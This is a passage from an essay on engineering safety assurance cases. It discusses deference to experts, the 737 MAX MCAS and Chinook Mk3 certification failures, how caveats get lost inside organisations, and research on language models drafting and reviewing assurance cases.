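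They also concede that most methods, including their own, are not very sensitive to one weak sub-claim among many. The protection therefore comes from the people who judge the argument first, and the arithmetic adds little. If those people wrongly accept the assumption about the bags, a later calculation will probably not reveal their mistake. Graydon and Holloway's examples are a good reason not to use a total as a pass mark, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not really defend that use. They wrote in 2024 that the absolute values of the probabilities "carry little significance" and that the probabilities are meant for comparing arguments, or parts of one argument.

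### When a figure helps

Words can mislead people too. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where differing interpretations of "fair chance" contributed to the failure. They also give the Challenger disaster as an example of numbers misleading people. Engineers had serious worries about the shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that left out much of the uncertainty.

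A figure is most useful when it helps people compare one doubt with another. Suppose the pump's case puts the chance of an overdose at 1 in a million infusions if the argument is correct. If the argument is wrong, the assessor thinks the chance might be 1 in 1,000. With 99 per cent confidence in the argument, the overall chance is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 11 in a million. Ten of those 11 come from the 1 per cent chance that the argument is wrong. The hospital would therefore gain very little by buying a more reliable limiter, and much more by checking the argument again. The director can see this from the calculation, but not from "11 in a million" on its own.

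Confidence in the assurance case also affects how much engineers can conclude from experience. If a system has run for a certain number of hours without a failure, and they know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is about 50 per cent. If they were already 95 per cent confident that it contained no critical faults, Bloomfield and Rushby say they can expect roughly ten times as many further hours without a critical failure. This is part of how regulators can approve aircraft, since testing alone would take around 115,000 years to show that catastrophic failures are rare enough. The tenfold estimate is justified only if there are good reasons for the 95 per cent figure, because the calculation gives the same result even if someone picked that figure because it sounded cautious.

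### Understanding, or a longer list

Searching for defeaters should build understanding, because people have to work out how a system could fail before they can say what would reveal the failure. There is very little evidence on whether it does. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report that two reviewers found it valuable to weigh evidence with confirmation measures, but that the outputs were "not directly useful". The two reviewers were on a team that included one of the method's inventors, but their experience is what one would expect if the benefit comes from making the estimates rather than reading them.

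A list of defeaters, or doubts about the case, can mislead a director, who usually reads it after other people have done the thinking. Bloomfield and Rushby hope that recorded defeaters will save assessors time, because assessors may find their own questions already answered. But a reader who sees 200 doubts, each with a neat refutation, may assume that the team thought of everything and stop looking. Teams have some incentive to produce such a list, since the manifesto ties confidence to the "number and severity" of the defeaters the team has dealt with. Listing easy doubts also takes less effort now that language models can generate them.

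Where people look for doubts matters more than how many they find. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check the system against its safety requirements. Investigators have traced the failures to the requirements themselves, and sometimes to the hazard analysis behind them. In the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the requirements did not cover a fault in a single sensor. A reviewer could have written many defeaters about coding errors in that aircraft without addressing this gap in the requirements.

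Bloomfield and Rushby try to keep arguments short. They want specialists to develop and review work such as hazard analysis separately, so the main argument only has to refer to that work and justify its use. This makes the argument easier to follow, but the director then has to trust the specialists.

If the doubt about the bags is entry 143 of 200 in the pump's list of doubts, the director may well sign without reaching it. The hospital could instead put the unresolved and accepted doubts on the first page, ordered by the harm each could do, and move the refuted ones to an appendix. An assessor could then ask the director which doubt worries them most and what would happen to a patient if it were justified. A director who answers "the bags" and can explain how a patient would get 16 milligrams has learned something from the list.

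## Relying on other people's understanding

When a director's list of doubts refers to a specialist's hazard analysis, the director has to decide whether to accept the analysis without checking it. Anyone who approves a complex system faces the same decision. The infusion pump's case draws on software, motors, pharmacy and nursing, and nobody at the hospital is an expert in all four. The specialists depend on other people too, since the engineer who wrote the limiter's code probably could not explain how its processor works.

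### Hardwig's case for taking an expert's word

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig asks whether it can be rational to believe something without having the evidence for it. Suppose the pharmacist has good reasons to believe that every bag is at the expected concentration. The director has not seen those reasons and might not be able to follow them, but has good reasons to believe that the pharmacist has them. Hardwig's argument implies that the director then has good reasons to believe this too.

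Hardwig argues that deferring to an expert is sometimes more rational than thinking for oneself, even if thinking for oneself seems more responsible. A lay person who insists on it will often end up with worse-founded beliefs than the expert's. Experts also defer to each other, as in his example of a physics paper whose 99 authors had to rely on one another because no single person had all the skills the experiment needed. He concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence, and perhaps without fully understanding them, or the knowledge belongs to the group as a whole. The second option is little help to a hospital, where one person has to answer for the decision.

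There is also a practical argument for deference. Suppose, using invented figures, that a software specialist would catch 90 per cent of the serious faults in the limiter's code, and the director would catch 30 per cent after a month of study. A director who trusted only their own reading would miss 70 per cent of the serious faults instead of 10 per cent. Patients would also spend that month on the old pumps, which may be worse. A director who defers is still responsible for whom they asked, what they asked, and what they did with the reply.

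This is a strong reason to believe the pharmacist about today's bags, but a weaker reason to rely on the pharmacist's assurance for years while running a ward, because the director also has to recognise when that assurance no longer applies.

### Judging the people instead of the aeroplane

The sociologist John Downer's article *Trust and Technology* (2010) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a regulator in much the same position as the director, certifies new airliner designs. Engineers who build and test a machine learn a great deal that they never write down. For example, they test jet engines by firing dead birds into them, and it takes experience to judge whether the result shows what would happen in a real flock. An inspector who reads the test report does not have that experience.

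The FAA therefore delegates much of the technical assessment to people who work for the manufacturers. In Downer's account, it judges whether it can trust the people who build an aeroplane rather than fully assessing the aeroplane itself. Critics often see this as a sign that the industry has captured its regulator. Downer thinks even an incorruptible regulator would face the same barrier, because most of the knowledge it needs is inside the companies.

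The results have generally been very good. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, the FAA asked a panel of its own staff who had not worked on the MAX, along with members from NASA and nine other aviation authorities, to review how it had certified their flight controls. In its opening letter, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports a worldwide average over five years of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. In the United States, one airline passenger had died in more than ten years. The letter gives the FAA's certification process much of the credit. That does not prove that delegation made flying safer, but delegation seems unlikely to be reckless in itself when most of the world's aviation authorities use it.

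But judging people also has a weakness, because a regulator learns whether engineers are trustworthy mainly from their past work, and a company can keep its reputation for years after changing its managers, deadlines or the kind of aircraft it builds.

### When deference is warranted

Barrett and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a decision maker can rely on part of a safety case. With direct grasp, the decision maker can reconstruct, explain and defend that part themselves. With warranted deference, they cannot reconstruct it, but they know what it contributes to the argument and can defend their trust in the understanding of the people who wrote it. Barrett and colleagues want decision makers to mark which one they are using for each part, and to justify every deference, so that anyone can see which parts the decision maker understands directly and which they take on trust.

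Under this definition, deferring requires some understanding, so someone who says "pharmacy handles the bags" without knowing that the dose depends on the bags is not deferring.

There are at least five ways the pharmacist's assurance could be wrong without the director finding out, and each suggests a condition for justifying such trust.

| Condition | What can happen without it | What the director can ask |
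|---|---|---|
| Relevant competence | The pharmacist knows the drugs but not how the pump calculates a dose | "What would the pump do with a double-strength bag?" |
| Independence | The pharmacist chose the supplier and would be embarrassed by a problem | "Who would be worse off if the answer were no?" |
| Access to evidence | The pharmacist saw the order forms but none of the bags | "What did you look at, and what could you not get?" |
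| A route for dissent | A technician has doubts, but only the head of pharmacy may speak to the director | "Who disagrees, and may I talk to them?" |
| Knowledge of what follows from an error | The director thinks of concentration as a labelling detail | "If this is wrong, what happens to a patient?" |

Competence, independence and access all affect whether the pharmacist would say something different if the bags were wrong. If the pharmacist would say the same thing either way, the assurance is worth no more than the manager's signature copied from an old order form. A route for dissent is needed because honest, well-informed experts still make mistakes, and a colleague is often the first to notice. The director has to meet the last condition personally, and it also determines how strict to be about the others, since an error that would cost the hospital a few pounds doesn't need a second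 opinion.

The director needs some knowledge to apply these conditions, but judging whether somebody understands a subject is usually easier than mastering it. For example, the director doesn't need a pharmacy degree to recognize a gap in a pharmacist's understanding if the pharmacist cannot say what a double-strength bag would do.

Competence and independence are harder to find in the same person. The people who know the limiter best work for its manufacturer, and an outsider with nothing to gain from the sale will know it less well. The hospital can reasonably use both, by going through the details with the manufacturer's engineers and paying an outsider to check the most important parts, but someone has to know which parts those are.

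### What the FAA knew about MCAS

In March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX, a new version of a much older airliner. Its flight control computer contained software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS activated on both flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

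Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds because the aircraft did not behave acceptably near a stall without it. The panel's letter describes this as a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS". Boeing had briefed some FAA staff, although the panel never saw what was in those briefings. But the information was fragmented and went to groups that had little contact with each other. Many of the certification documents were revisions of documents for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was spread over several of them. Boeing did not update the certification plans, or some of the safety documents, when it extended MCAS to low speeds. The panel concluded that the FAA's technical staff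 would not have learned from the documents how Boeing had built MCAS, which signals it used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

The FAA also received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. The full analysis, including important assumptions, stayed in Boeing's internal documents. MCAS was also removed from the draft flight crew manual, so the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of it either.

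Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the work to a unit of about 1,500 people inside Boeing, which it had authorised to make certification decisions on its behalf. It first delegated acceptance of about 40 per cent of the project's certification plans, and later delegated more. It originally kept the safety documents related to MCAS, but then delegated those too.

These arrangements did badly on all five conditions. Boeing's engineers probably knew more about the aircraft than anyone else, so competence was mainly a problem at the FAA. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. It assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, and some of them were new to the work.

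Independence was weak because Boeing employed the people who acted for the FAA, and the panel found signs of undue pressure on them. The FAA also had poor access to evidence, as the summary of the hazard assessment shows. Engineers in Boeing's unit faced obstacles to raising dissent, too. They were supposed to try to solve any difficulty inside the unit first, and could contact the FAA directly only to understand one of its documented methods better. They then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation.

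On the consequences of an error, one assumption mattered a great deal. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated wrongly, a pilot would recognise the problem within one second and react within three more. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so in that time it would move

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees,

which a pilot should be able to correct. At the same rate, a pilot who took eight seconds would have to deal with more than two degrees. The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The panel found no studies to support the figure, and several in which pilots took much longer. To ask about it, an official at the FAA did not need to understand Boeing's code, only that the safety of the design depended on how fast a surprised pilot would react.

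The panel says that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA provides adequate engagement and oversight. It also believes that the FAA's involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. Nobody can test that belief, and the panel held it knowing that both flights had crashed, but it gave specific reasons. MCAS used the stabiliser to change how heavy the controls felt to the pilot, a use that the regulations did not address. If the FAA's technical staff had known this, they would probably have demanded a separate paper on it, and that paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

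Downer's barrier explains only part of this failure. The FAA could not have matched Boeing's knowledge of the aircraft, but it did not need to. It needed a short description of what MCAS did, what it depended on and what had changed. People at Boeing could have written one in an afternoon. Without that description, the FAA delegated the safety documents before it knew how much depended on them.

### Eight helicopters that nobody could approve

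The UK's Ministry of Defence (MOD) had nearly the opposite problem with the Chinook Mk3. It bought the helicopters and then refused to rely on software that it could not examine.

The National Audit Office's *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004) describes how this happened. In 1995, the MOD decided that eight of the 14 Chinooks it was buying should have a longer range, night vision sensors and better navigation. The new displays did not fit in the existing cockpit. The Royal Netherlands Air Force had Chinooks with a fully digital cockpit, but the MOD could not afford that within its £259 million budget. It chose a mixture of old dials and new digital displays.

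The contract did not require anyone to analyse the cockpit software to UK defence standards. The MOD thought it would not need this, because the displays were based on the Dutch ones and it could write a safety case by pointing to the similarity. In effect, it planned to rely on other people's understanding of a different cockpit. The argument from similarity failed because no other Chinook had this mixture of parts.

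By December 2001, the MOD had accepted all eight helicopters from the contractor. They met the contract and in some respects exceeded it. But nobody could demonstrate that the flight instruments were reliable enough, so the MOD allowed the helicopters to fly only above 500 feet, clear of cloud, and when the pilot could navigate by looking out of the window. Under these restrictions, the helicopters could be used only for limited trials.

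The Public Accounts Committee's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009) blames the "appalling decision" to buy the aircraft without securing access to the source code, the instructions that programmers write. This may overstate how much access would have helped. One of the main contractors later offered some of its software data, but the National Audit Office warned that analysing it would be slow and expensive and might not succeed, because the old software did not suit the checking methods. If the MOD had asked for access before signing, it could have discovered this while it could still choose another cockpit.

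Nobody showed that the software was dangerous. In 2004 the National Audit Office described the problem as a lack of evidence, though it later said in a press notice that the software "did not meet UK military airworthiness standards". The difference matters little to the person deciding whether to let a crew fly into cloud, because the standard exists to provide that evidence, and having no known faults means little when nobody has been able to look for them.

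Refusing approval also put people at risk. According to the Public Accounts Committee, British troops in Afghanistan had fewer helicopters and made more dangerous journeys by road. For special operations, the forces fitted older Chinooks with a night-flying package that made them harder to fly. A decision maker who refuses to defer should therefore compare the risk of accepting the system with the risk of doing without it. Keeping the Mk3s on the ground might still have been the better choice, but the comparison would also have shown how urgently the MOD needed a solution.

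The MOD's first attempt to make its Chinook Mk3 helicopters usable progressed slowly, and in 2007 it decided to convert them to a standard similar to that of the Chinooks it already flew. By then, the expected total cost had reached about £422 million, according to the National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence Chinook Mk3 helicopters*. The converted helicopters would be less capable, but the MOD had some prospect of understanding their cockpits.

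### Keeping enough knowledge inside

The Chinook was an early example of a wider problem. In January 2025, four parts of the US government, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the military research agency DARPA and the National Security Agency, described a "software understanding gap". As Bloomfield summarises it, investment in producing software has outstripped investment in understanding it for decades. The owners and operators of important systems therefore cannot verify that those systems work, or that they are safe and secure.

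The agencies concentrate on software that is secure by design and that mathematicians can prove correct. Bloomfield agrees that such proofs would greatly increase confidence, but argues that people would still need to know whether the mathematical model fits the real system and how far to trust the tools that produced the proof. Specialists would also have to explain the result to decision makers. For the pump, somebody might prove that the limiter blocks every dose it calculates to be above the limit. The proof would be a real improvement on 5,000 tests, but the director would still learn nothing from it about the bags.

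Nuclear regulators take a more modest approach and make the buyer keep enough knowledge of its own. ONR looks for an "intelligent customer", which knows what it needs from a contractor and why, and can specify the work, supervise it and judge the result. It does not have to be able to do the work itself. The purpose is to ensure that at least some of the people who understand the plant work for the buyer.

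Suppose the hospital pays an outside company to fill its bags. To be an intelligent customer, it needs at least one member of staff, perhaps a part-time pharmacist, who can write the required concentration into the contract, insist on hearing about any change of supplier, test a bag and reject a delivery. If the hospital saves that salary, nobody there will know which questions to ask the company, and the director will not see the loss in any report. The MOD lacked this sort of knowledge when it signed the contract for the Chinooks. The contract specified only 32 of the 100 features that the MOD had listed as essential, and for most of the missing features the National Audit Office found no record of why the MOD had done nothing to obtain them.

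The people in an organisation who understand the system may also have written its case, so a bad case can go unchallenged. At nuclear sites, staff who are independent of the authors therefore assess the safety cases. A UK nuclear site licence also requires a nuclear safety committee to advise the operator. If the operator intends to reject the committee's advice, it has to tell the regulator, ONR, and give its reasons, so the committee's objections can reach ONR without depending on one manager's goodwill.

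These practices cost money and can become formalities. QinetiQ was independent of the Nimrod's manufacturer and still signed without reading the reports. A small team of in-house experts can also fall behind as contractors change their methods, or come to see the contractors as colleagues. Independent assessors also need access to more than what the manufacturer selects, or they may learn very little. This is as true of a hospital's assessor as of the outside evaluators whom AI companies invite to test their models.

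### How a caveat disappears on the way up

Even when the right person understands a danger, the decision maker may never hear of it. Suppose an engineer at the pump's manufacturer knows that nobody has tested the limiter with the stronger bags. The engineer tells the head of research, who tells the chief technology officer, who tells the chief executive. As an illustration, assume that each handover preserves the caveat with a probability of 0.9, and that the handovers are independent. The probability that it reaches the chief executive is

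0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73,

or 73 per cent. Each of these people passes on nine caveats in ten, which most organisations would consider good, and the chief executive still misses more than a quarter of them. If there are ten separate caveats, the chance that all ten arrive is about 4 per cent.

In practice, some caveats are more likely to be lost than others, and people have the most reason to soften those that would delay a launch. If each handover preserves these caveats with a probability of 0.7, only about 34 per cent get through three handovers. A caveat can also get through but lose its meaning. "Nobody has tested the stronger bags, which would double the dose" might become "some bag testing outstanding", and the chief executive could read that and sign.

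Better summaries help less than one might hope. For a 95 per cent chance of arrival over three handovers, each would have to preserve the caveat more than 98 per cent of the time. A second route does more. If the engineer can also write directly to the chief executive, and that message gets through with a probability of 0.9, the caveat is lost only when both routes fail:

0.27 × 0.1 ≈ 0.03.

The chance of arrival rises to about 97 per cent. This calculation assumes that the routes fail independently, which they will not if the engineer fears for their job. An engineer who has to send a copy to the head of research before writing to the chief executive has, in effect, only one route.

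The chief executive cannot hear directly from every engineer about every product, so somebody has to select which messages get through. The executive can at least choose a few parts of the case where an error would kill someone, and ask the people who did that work what they would want to know before signing.

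## Assurance cases written or reviewed by AI

An executive may want to ask the people who wrote a hazard analysis what they would want to know before signing. If a language model (a program that generates text from patterns in its training text) wrote the analysis, there may be no such people to ask. The executive can ask the model instead and will get a fluent answer, but the model has no first-hand experience of the pharmacy.

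Companies have good reasons to want the help. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, mention that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. The FAA's roadmap for AI safety already says that certification documents "can also be auto generated", as Graydon and Lehman (2025) quote it in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. Researchers have tried language models in four parts of the work:

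| Use | Input | Process | Output | Where people may gain or lose understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | A requirement and the product's documents | The model searches the documents and writes claims with references | A draft case | The draft may expose missing evidence, but its author can skip the thinking |
| Translating | A claim in ordinary English | The model rewrites it in a form that software can reason with | A formal claim | A claim that resists translation may be muddled, but details can vanish unnoticed |
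| Challenging | A claim or a whole case | The model generates reasons for doubt | A list of defeaters | An unexpected doubt may start an investigation, but a long list may replace one |
| Reviewing | A finished case and a set of criteria | The model looks for faults and suggests repairs | A review report | The reviewer gains time for harder questions, but may stop reading the case |

### Which effort is worth keeping

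Bloomfield (2025), in a talk called *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, distinguishes two types of struggle. People produce a good case because of Type 1 struggle and despite Type 2 struggle. Working out how the infusion pump could give an overdose is Type 1, because that is how an author discovers that the dose depends on the bags. Renumbering forty claims after deleting one is Type 2, and sparing the author that work would not make the case worse.

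Many tasks combine routine work with a chance to learn about the system. Finding the bench record for the pump's motor and copying its reference number into the case is dull work that software could do in a second. But an engineer who opens the record to find the number may notice flows above the limit that the summary does not mention. If a tool fetches the reference instead, the engineer saves ten minutes but loses the chance to notice those flows.

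Bloomfield wants people to evaluate how automation affects both the work and understanding. Graydon and Lehman are more doubtful that automation would save much effort. They think the hard part of an assurance case is the thinking, which nobody can automate, so a company may be risking safety only to reduce typing.

### The NASA survey

Graydon and Lehman of NASA surveyed the research in March 2025 to find out whether there was "any science behind the buzz". They found 14 works on language models and assurance cases. Seven proposed generating arguments, six proposed generating defeaters, and four proposed translating parts of an argument into formal logic; some proposed more than one of these. Only eight of the 14 described a test of whether the idea worked.

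Some of these tests were quizzes. One team asked a model 13 factual questions about a notation, such as whether a parent element can have several children, and six questions that required small examples. The answers are in manuals available online, so a good score is weak evidence that the model could argue that a pump is safe.

Six of the works tested whether a model could reproduce something people had already written. Graydon and Lehman raise two strong objections to these tests. The human examples came from papers published before the models' training ended, so a model might have been repeating them. The examples were also small and academic, and left out much of what real certification requires. A third kind of test compared models or prompts with each other, which can identify the best of them but can't show whether it is good enough.

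Graydon and Lehman concluded in their survey that no study had demonstrated that the tools work, and that there was no evidence of an ability that would extend to a full safety argument in any field. Much stronger models have appeared in the year and a half since, but they mainly criticized what researchers had measured. People still have to supervise the output, and a better model does not show how well they do it. Graydon and Lehman point out that this is unknown, and that supervising is a different task from writing.

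### Drafting from a company's own files

*An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most complete recent attempts at drafting assurance cases with AI. The researchers worked with Catalink, a small company whose PATROLIoT system monitors rural areas for wildfires using sensors and a camera. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires Catalink to show that the product is secure.

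For each case, Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open language model, received one requirement of the Act and a short description of the product. It searched the company's files, using the results to choose each next search, and stopped when it judged that it had found enough. It then wrote the case as claims, arguments and evidence. In total, the model produced 70 cases covering seven requirements.

Of the 356 pieces of evidence in these cases, 307 (86 per cent) referred to a company document. Ikhwantri and colleagues say this measures whether a reader can trace the evidence, which may still be wrong or irrelevant. They suggest that the other 49 pieces point to gaps in the company's documents. Finding such gaps would be useful, because the assumption about the pump's bags was also unsupported. However, the model may have missed a document that exists, so somebody who knows the files has to check.

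They also trained a second, smaller model to judge whether each statement supports the one above it. It was right on 88 per cent of a test set taken from an independent auditor's records, or about 21 of only 24 pairs of statements. The manager responsible for the product then reviewed a sample of the model's judgements and agreed with only 42 per cent, though "unsure" was also a possible answer. The low figure is more believable because the manager co-authored the study, and any bias would probably have raised it.

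The study shows that a small company can generate traceable drafts on its own computers without sending confidential files to anyone. It did not test what Catalink's staff understood about their product's security afterwards. This gap matters more than usual because the Act lets the maker of such a product do its own assessment. The staff could accept the draft without working through it, and no outside assessor would have to read it.

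### Translating claims into logic

Software can check an argument much more thoroughly if the claims are in a formal language. Bloomfield tested whether a model could translate claims into such a language, using 285 anonymised examples from real safety cases. Google's Gemini Pro reduced each claim to a subject, a verb and an object. It then turned the result back into English so that people and software could compare it with the original.

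| Result | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct match | 101 | 35% |
| Small differences, same meaning | 148 | 52% |
| Meaning changed or lost | 36 | 13% |

Simple statements mostly came through well, and the losses were often in the qualifications. "Socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities", and another claim lost the words "necessary to support safe operations". The pump's claim that the limiter refuses every command "that it calculates to be above the stored limit" could lose its qualification too. A formal version with only the claim that the limiter refuses commands above the limit would omit "it calculates", the words that would lead a careful reader to ask what the calculation depends on.

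A 13 per cent error rate also builds up. If each of the pump's three sub-claims had the same independent chance of surviving translation, the chance that all three would survive is

0.87³ ≈ 0.66,

or about two in three. The software could then check the logic perfectly and still be checking a different argument from the one the engineers wrote.

Translating back into English catches many of these errors but not all. For example, the phrase "Threat assessment by system architecture", from the sample, has no verb, so the model has to supply one. If it adds "is adequate" when the author meant only that somebody had performed the assessment, the translation back will also contain "is adequate", and the two machine versions will match despite the error.

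Bloomfield suggests that a claim that is hard to formalise probably needs attention anyway, because it is complicated, contains a negative or leaves something out. An author will understand the case better after deciding what "threat assessment" was supposed to say about the system, but not after letting the model decide. Bloomfield expects clearer instructions and some sorting of the claims beforehand to reduce the model's error rate, and current models would probably do better still.

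### Generating doubts and grading them

By 2024, researchers were using language models to look for defeaters. CoDefeater, an early tool by Gohar and colleagues, had some preliminary success. Graydon and Lehman describe a test in which a model had to find defeaters for 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. It fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had found. But finding defeaters that people already know about is of limited use to them. The hospital would gain most from doubts that its own staff had missed, which this kind of test doesn't count.

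Graydon and Lehman also ask what the search for defeaters adds to ordinary hazard analysis. Some published defeaters are things that can break, such as the power supply. If the hazard analysis already covers these failures, the model has repeated that work less systematically. If the analysis missed them, the hospital should redo it.

A model can generate doubts (defeaters) faster than people can judge them, so researchers have started to automate the judging too. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) used 172 defeaters that GPT-4 generated for a 2024 study, 75 about a car's adaptive cruise control and 97 about the collider. Two reviewers had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it identified what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered.

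The reviewers disagreed a great deal. On why the cruise control defeaters mattered, they gave the same mark to 42 of the 75, or 56 per cent. Because both gave mostly high marks, they would have agreed on about 57 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For two people who had both worked with experts in the field, it was −0.02 on whether a machine-generated reason for doubt was a good one, and no higher than 0.44 on any question.

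Rohlinger and colleagues trained a classifier on defeaters that the reviewers had mostly agreed about and tested it on the rest. They report an average score of 0.84 out of 1 against both reviewers together, but the classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.69 against each reviewer separately. On the 42 disputed cruise control defeaters, it gave full marks for the reason to 40, while one reviewer gave them to 27 and the other to 22. A grader that approves nearly everything won't help an engineer with 172 doubts choose the ten there is time to investigate.

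Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro for defeaters to claims in a report from a project called Hardens, and compared the two lists. Both covered many of the same risks, including faulty tools and missing requirements, but Gemini's also included challenges to the logic of the assurance case. From the overlap, he estimated that the roughly 40 defeaters listed came from a total of about 70. The overlap between two human reviewers can similarly give a rough idea of how many fallacies both missed. He called the figures speculative. The estimated total is probably too low, because two models that learned from much the same text will tend to find and miss the same things, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

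Neither model produced the defeater he thought most important, though they found the general class it belonged to. He knew which defeater mattered most because he already understood the subject. A director without that knowledge would have had a long, sensible list and no way to tell that the most important defeater was missing. He thought the dialogue supported understanding and that refining his prompts helped him be clear. He also found the dialogue "somewhat addictive" and warned that it can replace actual thinking.

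### A model as the reviewer

In November 2025, Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers of four published assurance cases. The cases covered two car systems, a messaging server and an infusion pump for pain relief. The models applied the stages of Tim Kelly's review method one at a time, with three prompt styles and five repetitions, which produced 960 reviews. One team member rated every review.

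The table gives the average usefulness ratings when the prompt contained step-by-step instructions and an example of a human review. A rating of 1 means totally useful and 5 means not useful.

| Stage of the review | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what supports what | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Checking structure and labels | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
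| Checking that the case explains itself | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Trying to defeat the argument | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

Three of the four models were clearly most useful for checking structure, which requires the least knowledge of the system. They did worst at judging whether a case explains itself, partly because they had not seen the documents it cites and so complained about things those documents explain. For the same reason, no model could have opened the pump's bench record, as a reviewer does.

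The infusion pump's assurance case has two different claims labelled G3. One states that the pump guards against giving too much of the drug, and has no evidence beneath it. DeepSeek-R1 identified this gap and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. The other states that the pump guards against giving too little, and does have evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both claims lacked support, but was wrong about the second. A false alarm like this takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time. Missed gaps are worse, and all four models sometimes missed claims that were marked as unfinished.

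The scores the models gave the cases agreed with each other hardly more than they would by chance, and sometimes less. There was no list of known faults to check the reviews against, so the ratings of the reviews reflect one informed reader's opinion. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models can assist human reviewers but cannot replace them.

Newer models have overtaken all four, and their successors probably make fewer mistakes. That is good for the reviews, but it makes the supervisor's job odder. Somebody who checks 285 translated claims with a 13 per cent error rate will meet a mistake every eight claims or so, and will stay alert. If a better model makes one mistake in 500, the chance of meeting none in the whole set is

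(1 − 1/500)²⁸⁵ ≈ 0.57.

More than half the time, the supervisor would read everything and find no mistakes. After a few such cases, most people would start to skim, and the remaining mistake might be the one about the bags.

### Building a case from theories

As part of Clarissa, a project funded by DARPA, Bloomfield and his colleagues took a different approach to automation and developed a Synthesis Assistant that assembles cases by applying logical rules. The user supplies the top claim, a description of the system's structure, the available evidence, known defeaters and a set of theories. A theory is a reusable statement of how one kind of claim follows from others. For example, a system meets its requirements if it meets both those about what it does and those about how well it does it. The software applies the theories step by step and draws the resulting case.

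For the pump, an engineer might write a theory that a dose is safe if the rate multiplied by the concentration is below the limit for the drug. The software would require evidence about the concentration whenever someone used the theory. A language model might include the concentration in one draft and omit it from the next.

Bloomfield argues that this shifts reviewers' effort from reading every branch of the case to checking whether the theories are valid, whether they apply to this system, and whether the tools are trustworthy. If a hospital group buys 12 models of pump, its reviewers could study the theory of safe doses once, in depth, and then check whether it fits each model. The software can also find evidence that no claim uses, and generate every case that meets a given condition so that people can compare them.

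The gain depends entirely on the theory. If the theory omits concentration, all 12 cases will omit it too, and their consistency will look reassuring. The method also brings back the translation problem, because somebody has to put the claims into formal language before the software can use them.

Bloomfield raises five objections to his own approach. The most familiar is that a language model may generate a structure that is plausible but wrong, with errors that reviewers find hard to see. This risk applies wherever a model prepares material for the assistant. Another objection is that many fields have no reusable theories yet, and the method saves nothing without them. This would waste money but should not endanger anybody.

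He also concedes that a theory may be as hard to understand as the case it replaces. The director could follow the theory of safe doses in five minutes, but a theory about how software failures combine might be too hard for most directors to follow, and they would then defer to its author.

The fourth objection is that when people review a case together, they argue, get sidetracked and notice problems nobody was looking for, and AI could take away some of these chances. Bloomfield observes that even editorial problems can lead to "Eureka moments". A reviewer who complains that "the bag" is ambiguous may discover that the engineer meant the bag in the test laboratory and the pharmacist meant the one on the ward. If software had produced a tidy case, there would have been no clumsy sentence to prompt that discovery.

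His last objection, which he calls tethering loss, is that a generated case may be internally consistent but no longer match how people use the system. It is probably the most serious of the five, because reviewers could check every theory and rule and still miss it unless someone compared the case with what happens on the ward.

These benefits and objections are still hypotheses. Bloomfield describes the work as preliminary and reports no trial comparing reviewers who used the assistant with reviewers who did not.

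### Epistemic debt

The best measurement of what people lose when AI does their work comes from programming. Epistemic debt is the gap that opens when output grows faster than people's understanding of it. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) randomly assigned 78 novice programmers to three groups of 26 to test for it.

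Each person had 90 minutes to build a small web application that let students choose courses. One group worked without AI. Another had free use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last group had the same model but had to explain in their own words how its code worked before adding it to their program. A second model, GPT-4o, marked each explanation from 1 to 5. Anyone who scored below 3 got two or three guiding questions and had to try again.

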